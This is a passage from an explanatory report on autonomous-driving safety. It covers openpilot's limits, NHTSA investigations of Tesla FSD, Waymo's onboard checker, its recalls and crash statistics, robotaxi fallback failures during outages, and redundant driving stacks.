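comma.ai's answer, in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, is that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action. If the driver is alert, this makes sense, because a system that stops helping leaves the driver with a normal car. If the driver has looked away, it is the same as having nobody in control. In a bend, a car whose steering assistance drops out may leave its lane unless someone steers. comma.ai recognised this in 2018 by requiring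 at least one second before such a loss of steering carried the car significantly off its path.

The driver's attention is therefore part of the safety case, and openpilot uses a camera to detect distraction and alert the driver. But according to the blog post, this code is in a Python file of the main software, while the C firmware enforces the brake cut-off and the command limits. The firmware can reliably check whether a command is too large and block it, but it has no comparable way to verify that a person is watching the road. comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

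### Tesla's monitor for blinded cameras

Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end driving network. In December 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). FSD relies entirely on cameras to sense the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor with the driver as its fallback.

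The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA closed the first phase on 18 March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In a second document of the same title, it opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, including one fatal crash and one that caused an injury.

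In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers therefore got no timely warning when the cameras were impaired, and had little reason to expect that the car would not brake.

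The same glare can defeat both the driving network and the software meant to supervise it, which is close to a common-cause failure. But the glare itself shows up in the camera image, so a good monitor could detect it and warn the driver even when it can't detect the car ahead. The hard part is deciding how sensitive to make the monitor. Responding every time the sun is low would produce many needless alerts, which drivers may learn to ignore, but waiting until the camera is almost completely blinded may make the warning too late.

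Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency is concerned about the monitor both in its original form and after the update. It also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes cannot be used to calculate a reliable rate.

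In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency inferred from the circumstances of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In one question, it asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and to supply any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

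NHTSA also requested the monitor's counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, along with every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. The two requests are related because a change that cuts false alarms can increase misses. The agency asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" as well, which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying only on cameras. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August 2026.

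Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA can close an engineering analysis without finding a defect, or can require a recall or other action if it finds one. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this stage as the one that typically precedes a recall. When NHTSA opened the analysis, it was also examining six more recent incidents.

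### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The other large investigation of FSD concerns cases in which the system took a wrong action, whereas in the low-visibility crashes it mostly failed to act. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened it in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

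In six crashes, a car with FSD engaged ran a red light and hit other vehicles in the junction. Four of the six caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car stopped completely, then drove off while the light was still red. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix it there. In other reports, cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, tried to turn into a road the wrong way or went straight on from a turn-only lane.

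Limits like openpilot's would not prevent these errors. A car that pulls away at a gentle 2 m/s² has moved 9 metres after three seconds, far enough to be inside a junction. A car that keeps within 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration can change lanes in about 2.4 seconds. Both manoeuvres are normal on a green light or a clear road. Whether they are dangerous depends on the traffic signal and the lane markings, which a cap on torque or acceleration doesn't take into account.

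NHTSA therefore focused on whether an unexpected manoeuvre can "forestall the driver's supervision". For example, a driver waiting at a red light has no reason to brake until the car moves, and by the time it has clearly started to move, it may already be in the path of crossing traffic. Some owners also complained that FSD gave no indication of what it was about to do.

By December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 4 media reports and 14 reports filed under its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to provide a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, state how long before the violation FSD had issued any alert, and judge whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA (2026) extended Tesla's deadline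 to 23 February 2026 and noted that 8,313 of the company's records still needed manual review in January. The figures of 14 crashes and 23 injuries date from the opening of the case and should not be taken as current totals.

Neither investigation had led to a recall, according to the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026).

Some fatal cases are harder to classify. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was on in a fatal crash in New Jersey. The car failed to brake for a stop sign, and the driver did not correct the error in time. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings. These reports group FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, and redactions limit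 what outsiders can learn about how each crash happened. They are evidence that supervision sometimes fails, but they don't show how often FSD was the cause.

### Watching the person who watches the road

Since 2024, Tesla has checked drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Digital Trends, citing the owner's manual, reports that this monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with dolls' heads.

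In October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed this from the car's data. If his account is correct, the driving network failed to stop the car, the attention monitor failed to wake him or stop the car, and he was unable to take over. All three safeguards would have had to fail for the crash to happen, but the second and third are closely linked because the monitor exists to keep the driver ready to take over.

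An earlier recall shows how hard it is to keep drivers engaged through software changes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and allowed the car to suspend the steering feature for people who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked, after finding crashes in vehicles that had received it. The recall concerned Autopilot, so it provides little evidence about how well FSD drives, but both products rely on the driver staying engaged.

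Tesla has since changed how the monitor works. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the monitor in the version released to the first customers in November 2026 works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, which should close some of the gap described in the manual. It is also less strict in the driver profiles that travel at higher speeds. This looks odd, since a car at 120 km/h covers a third more road than one at 90 km/h during the same lapse of attention. Without data on alerts and response times, it's hard to know whether drivers are now better supervised.

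### How much supervision catches

The crash files can't show how reliably drivers take over, because when a driver brakes in time, there is usually no crash to report. Owners' complaints provide some evidence, since they include incidents without a crash. Of the 58 incidents in NHTSA's red-light and wrong-way file, 44 came from complaints, and only three of those involved a crash. The driver probably stepped in during some of the other 41, and the road may have been clear in others, but the totals don't separate the two.

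Reaction times also depend on what the driver is reacting to. The 0.7 seconds in the steering example is for a driver who gets a warning. In the visibility crashes, the warning came late or not at all, so the driver first had to notice that something was wrong. At a red light, the driver had to realise that the car was starting to move and then decide that it shouldn't. NHTSA asked Tesla for all of its research on reaction times under FSD, including how it recruited participants. Recruitment matters because an employee who tests the system for a living and expects it to fail may respond much faster than an owner driving home from work.

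Drivers can also supervise a system less carefully as it improves. Digital Trends describes automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant as a machine handles routine work smoothly. Tesla's marketing may add to it. NHTSA asked the company to explain several public statements, including Musk's reply to a driver who asked whether he could text while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

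If Tesla's own collision rate is correct, personal experience is a poor guide to the risk. Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles with FSD engaged, so a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect one every 500 years. Someone who stops watching closely may therefore go for years without a bad outcome, and will reasonably feel that their trust in the system is justified. With more than a million users, these rare failures still cause many collisions overall.

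### Tesla's crash figures and what they compare

Tesla publishes the average distance between major collisions, which Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes as crashes in which an airbag deploys. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the figures from the company's October 2026 report for North America, which cover 12 months:

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
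|---|---|---|
| FSD, with a supervising driver | 6,006,200 | – |
| A person in a Tesla with active safety features on | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
| The average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

Tesla's headline claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human comes from the last row. Comparing FSD with other Teslas is more useful because the cars have similar ages, crash structures and emergency braking, and this comparison removes about two-thirds of the apparent advantage. The same comparison gave a ratio of 2.4 to 2.7 in an earlier period. Tesla also reports that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features in five European countries.

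The comparison with the average driver has other problems. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* summarises a Reuters investigation that found Tesla counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but all crashes, including minor ones, for the US fleet. The average US vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks many newer safety features. In June 2026, two senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. No independent body has audited the October figures.

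Even the comparison among Teslas doesn't isolate the effect of FSD. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may drive manually in a snowstorm or a crowded car park, which would put more of the difficult driving in the manual miles. A fair test would match the miles by road, weather, time of day and driver. FSD might keep a substantial lead in such a test, but the published ratio can't show whether it would.

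Crash counts also depend on the rule for attributing a crash to the system. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its visibility investigation. Suppose FSD drifts towards the wrong lane, and the driver disengages it eight seconds before impact but then loses control while correcting the error. Only NHTSA's window includes this crash. Five seconds will cover most sudden failures, but it may miss crashes that follow a botched handover to a driver who needs 10 seconds to regain full attention.

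As with the fire engines, FSD could have fewer major collisions than human drivers overall and still perform much worse than they do in low sun. Tesla's newest claim, that version 15 improved its "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, is even harder to interpret because the company has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline.

### When nobody is supervising

All of these collision figures describe FSD and a driver working together. If the driver leaves, the errors that drivers used to catch will cause collisions unless something else catches them. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose drivers prevent a share *p* of the major collisions that FSD would otherwise have. Without them, the distance between collisions falls from 6.0 million miles to

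6.0 million × (1 − *p*).

If *p* is one half, the distance is 3 million miles, better than for a person driving a Tesla. If *p* is about 66 per cent, FSD alone only matches that person. At about 89 per cent it matches Tesla's estimate for the average US driver, and at 95 per cent the distance falls to 300,000 miles, less than half that estimate. The calculation assumes the same roads and software, and it ignores crashes that drivers cause by taking over badly. But it shows that the supervised record is consistent with both a very safe driverless car and a poor one, depending on *p*, which can't be determined from the collision rate alone.

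Teslarati's *Tesla changes vehicle computers from 'AI' to 'SI,' reflecting President Trump change* (2026) reports that Tesla began unsupervised robotaxi rides, with no driver, in Miami on 3 July 2026. The service initially covered about 25 square miles and excluded the city centre and Miami Beach. Restricting the area is a safeguard because Tesla can test the system on those particular roads and avoid junctions that it handles badly. In November, Tesla expanded the area from about 31 to 59 square miles, adding the city centre and the beach. The cars now also run around the clock. Each of these changes increases the number of situations in which the network's decision is final.

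Unsupervised driving has not come to private cars as quickly as Tesla predicted. In April 2026, Musk said that customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD in the fourth quarter. By October, the company's head of AI software expected the first customer cars to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September, has no steering wheel or brake pedal. openpilot's first requirement, that a driver can always retake control by pressing the brake, therefore cannot apply to it, and engineers can't count on human control when they grade its hazards. Doing nothing is also not a safe response to a fault, because a car that stops steering or braking will keep moving. The vehicle needs its own fallback that can detect a problem and stop the car in a safe place, even if the main network or a camera has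 failed.

A day after the service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the Cybercab complies with federal vehicle rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). In October, the agency also began to review allegations that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* lists only one report to the agency and three from social media. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* gives the number of vehicles as about 1,000 and notes that NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. In a supervised Tesla, a driver who noticed the car speeding could slow it with the pedal.

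## Waymo: a structured model, an onboard checker and a crash record graded by severity

A driverless taxi and the company that runs it have to do what openpilot and FSD leave to a person. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities. Waymo trains its driving model as a whole but keeps some of its intermediate outputs readable, and a separate component checks each planned trajectory before the car follows it.

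### A jointly trained model with readable parts

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, is the fullest public description of the design. A sensor fusion encoder takes camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings (arrays of learned numbers). A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. A world decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map and generate trajectories for the car.

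During training, the error signal flows back through all of these parts, so the system is end-to-end in Guan and colleagues' sense. The objects and road layout elements are still readable while the car is driving, and the embeddings can carry details that these outputs leave out.

The embeddings also feed the decoder, so a correct list of objects doesn't prove that the trajectory accounts for those objects. DiffusionDrive, for example, had detected nearly every car it hit. The list is useful mainly because another component can check the trajectory against it before the car moves.

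Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, which reduces the risk that a single cause will disable all the car's sensors. Low sun can blind cameras, including a Tesla's, but it does not blind lidar or radar. Waymo also gives the model a stored map, so the car has some information about the road even when its sensor data is poor.

The vision-language model has a narrow role in driving decisions. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment, so it supplies hints to the faster parts of the system. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear. The encoder might treat the road as passable, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

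The full model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to approximate its behaviour and runs those in the car. Tests of the student models have to find any errors the copying introduces, or the onboard checker has to stop them on the road.

### Why Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end design

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued against networks that turn raw pixels directly into steering commands, on the grounds that people can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at Waymo's scale. He said that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake.

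Rare errors become routine in a large fleet. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, a dangerous plan that occurs once in a million miles would happen about four times a week.

Waymo did not publish the tests behind Thirumalai's statement, and Axios points out that the standards he wants for the industry favour a company with a long head start. The argument is also weaker against end-to-end systems that output a trajectory, because a checker can inspect the trajectory too.

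### A checker that is both independent and AI-based

Waymo calls its checker an "independent onboard validation layer". It checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to stop the car from following it.

In the same passage, Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A separate network can still be usefully independent if it has different training data and weaknesses. But a learned checker can make its own mistakes, and unlike a fixed limit on commands, it comes with no proof that it will recognise every situation where a traffic law applies.

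Even a fixed rule depends on its inputs. According to the December description, the world decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the checker relies heavily on those signals, an error in the shared encoder could both produce a bad trajectory and keep the checker from detecting it.

A small amount of sharing can remove most of the benefit of a good checker. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 100 million miles. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous trajectories come from perception errors that the checker shares, and that it misses all of these. The rate becomes

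(1 / 100,000) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 1 per million miles,

about a hundred times worse. Improving the checker's performance on the other nine-tenths would barely change this.

These numbers are invented because outsiders don't have the real ones. Outsiders can count Waymo's crashes in federal records and read its recall reports, but they can't tell from Waymo's descriptions which sensor data the checker processes independently, whether it runs on separate hardware, how often it rejects a plan or how many bad plans it lets through. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* explains how the company builds a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It covers hazards from the architecture, the car's behaviour and daily operations. Outsiders can judge the method from this paper, but they would need test results to judge the checker's independence. Waymo also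 hasn't published its constraints as formulas, unlike developers that use formal safe-distance rules.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the path. The priority-vehicle rule had not caused this problem until it interacted with the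 new predictions, the kind of dependence that Ullrich and colleagues warn is hard to find by testing parts separately.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

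The checker did not prevent these violations, and Waymo did not mention the checker in the recall report. A car that pulls away slowly past a bus, with nobody yet in front of it, breaks no limit based on physics, but a check against traffic law should have stopped it. The checker may have had no suitable rule for school buses at the time, or it may have relied on the same mistaken reading of the scene, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

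The remedy changed the order of priorities, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. The remedy removed the cause that Waymo had found, but violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the recall.

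One incident had a different cause, an error by the human fallback. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

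On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

When a fleet runs identical software, many vehicles can make the same error within hours. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the vehicles either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving immediately, but did not begin installing new software until 16 June.

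Waymo has also narrowed its operational design domain after a failure. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that an interim remedy applied the same day used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places likely to flood. Waymo can impose such restrictions quickly because it doesn't have to correct the network first. However, they reduce service and work only where the company can predict the hazard.

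### When a safe stop blocks the road

If a driverless car can't continue safely, its basic fallback is to stop, preferably at the side of the road, and get help. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and can direct the car to move somewhere, but the car still does the driving. Stopping removes most of the harm the car can do by hitting something, but other vehicles can still hit it, and a stopped car can strand its passengers or block emergency services.

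On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The driving model already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm the choice. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, which delayed some answers.

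Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven assistants can keep up. If traffic lights fail and each car asks ten times an hour, keeping up takes 67 assistants. With only 20 on duty, the backlog grows by 5,600 requests an hour, and any car waiting for an answer may be stopped in a junction.

The power cut also took down mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). It therefore increased the demand for remote help and damaged the connection that carries it, which is a common-cause failure of the fallback. Stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such gridlock may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

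Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. It then began an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. That should reduce unnecessary requests in the next blackout. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, when blocked streets could delay rescuers.

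Three months later, at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. Each car may have followed its fallback as designed, but some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one rider said that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides, and that his emergency calls kept disconnecting.

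Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. China then suspended new licences for driverless vehicles. The severity of a safe stop evidently depends on where the car is and how many others stop with it. One car stopped on a quiet street is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped on fast roads at night could cause a serious pile-up.

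A single badly placed stop can also cause a crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found this crash among Waymo's federal crash reports.

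### Counting crashes by how much harm they do

Waymo grades its crashes by outcome. It counts them in several overlapping categories and compares each count with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. These are the figures for 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
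|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury categories cover everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and count crashes regardless of fault. A crash with serious injuries also appears in the "any reported injury" row, so adding the rows would count it more than once.

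The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts for the same areas, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Local data matter because the benchmark injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The Waymo and human rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but both cars' miles are included in the total.

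Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

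The rarest outcomes have the widest uncertainty. The serious-injury figures imply three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of three has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.8. The true reduction would then lie between roughly 85 and 99 per cent, leaving aside uncertainty in the benchmark, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

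The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 in the benchmark, a reduction of 96 per cent. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, the mistake was almost always excessive caution.

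Waymo's crash comparison can miss some of the harm from that caution. It includes a crash only if something struck the Waymo vehicle. It would leave out the US 101 crash because the SUV hit the pickup, and because it excludes all freeway crashes. The same contact rule applies to human drivers, but robotaxis may stop in traffic more often than people do.

Severity can also be measured within a single crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have had more than five times the energy. But the comparison starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph. A careful person might have been driving more slowly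 outside a school at drop-off time, and Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave there.

### What independent researchers found

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own figure. In Austin, however, Clubic notes that the robotaxis crashed at a rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

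Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. This objection also applies to Tesla's figures. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses it. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference, although the study does not isolate sober, attentive drivers.

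Koopman argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and distract from unusual failures. The school-bus incidents fit this concern. They caused no collisions, so no row of the table counts them, even though they could have killed a child.

### How little a clean record can prove about deaths

Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−λ*n*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

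*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 200 million miles without a death, the bound would be 3 / 200 million, or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. So 200 million miles without a death could not rule out a rate worse than the national average. Over 271.3 million miles without a death, the bound would be 1.1, just below that average. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes motorways, country roads and drunk drivers, and because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles in crashes.

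Waymo's record also includes at least two crashes in which someone died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a passenger car whose driver then fled, according to *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on Waymo's Phoenix figures. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account points to an error by the Waymo.

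If every death counts regardless of fault, one fatal crash in the 271.3 million miles raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.7 per 100 million miles. Counting only the deaths that a Waymo caused might reduce the count to zero, but the human figure would then have to exclude crashes in which the driver was not at fault, which would lower it too.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it would prevent many deaths that people now cause. But these simulations can't reveal deaths from errors that people rarely make, such as stopping in a freeway lane because of a routing rule.

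Waymo would need about 2.4 billion miles without a fatality to show that its fatality rate is a tenth of the national average. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than ten further years, and the software would change many times in that period. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but a new release can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did. That release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. Even at the 2026 pace, the fleet would cover only about 33 million miles in two months, and having no fatalities over that distance could not rule out a fatality rate seven times the national average.

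## A rule-based driving stack beside the learned one: NVIDIA and Mobileye

Waymo's onboard layer checks plans that its driving model has already made. The chipmaker NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end model alongside a classical "stack", or complete chain of driving software. Each can perceive the road and plan a path. A car with two stacks needs a way to decide which to follow, and NVIDIA has described its method only in outline. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has published a mathematical test for unsafe driving and a scheme for choosing between systems that disagree.

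### Two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA uses the end-to-end stack for "core driving" and the classical stack for redundancy and guardrails. Kani adds in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution.

A second stack can correct errors of omission, which openpilot's limits on commands cannot. If the end-to-end model misses a stopped car, the classical stack can still plan to brake, as long as its own perception detects the car and the vehicle follows the classical stack's plan.

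The CLA is a Level 2 car, so a driver supervises it. eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes-Benz is putting the same two stacks in an S-Class designed for Level 4, where the car must handle its own failures within its operating domain.

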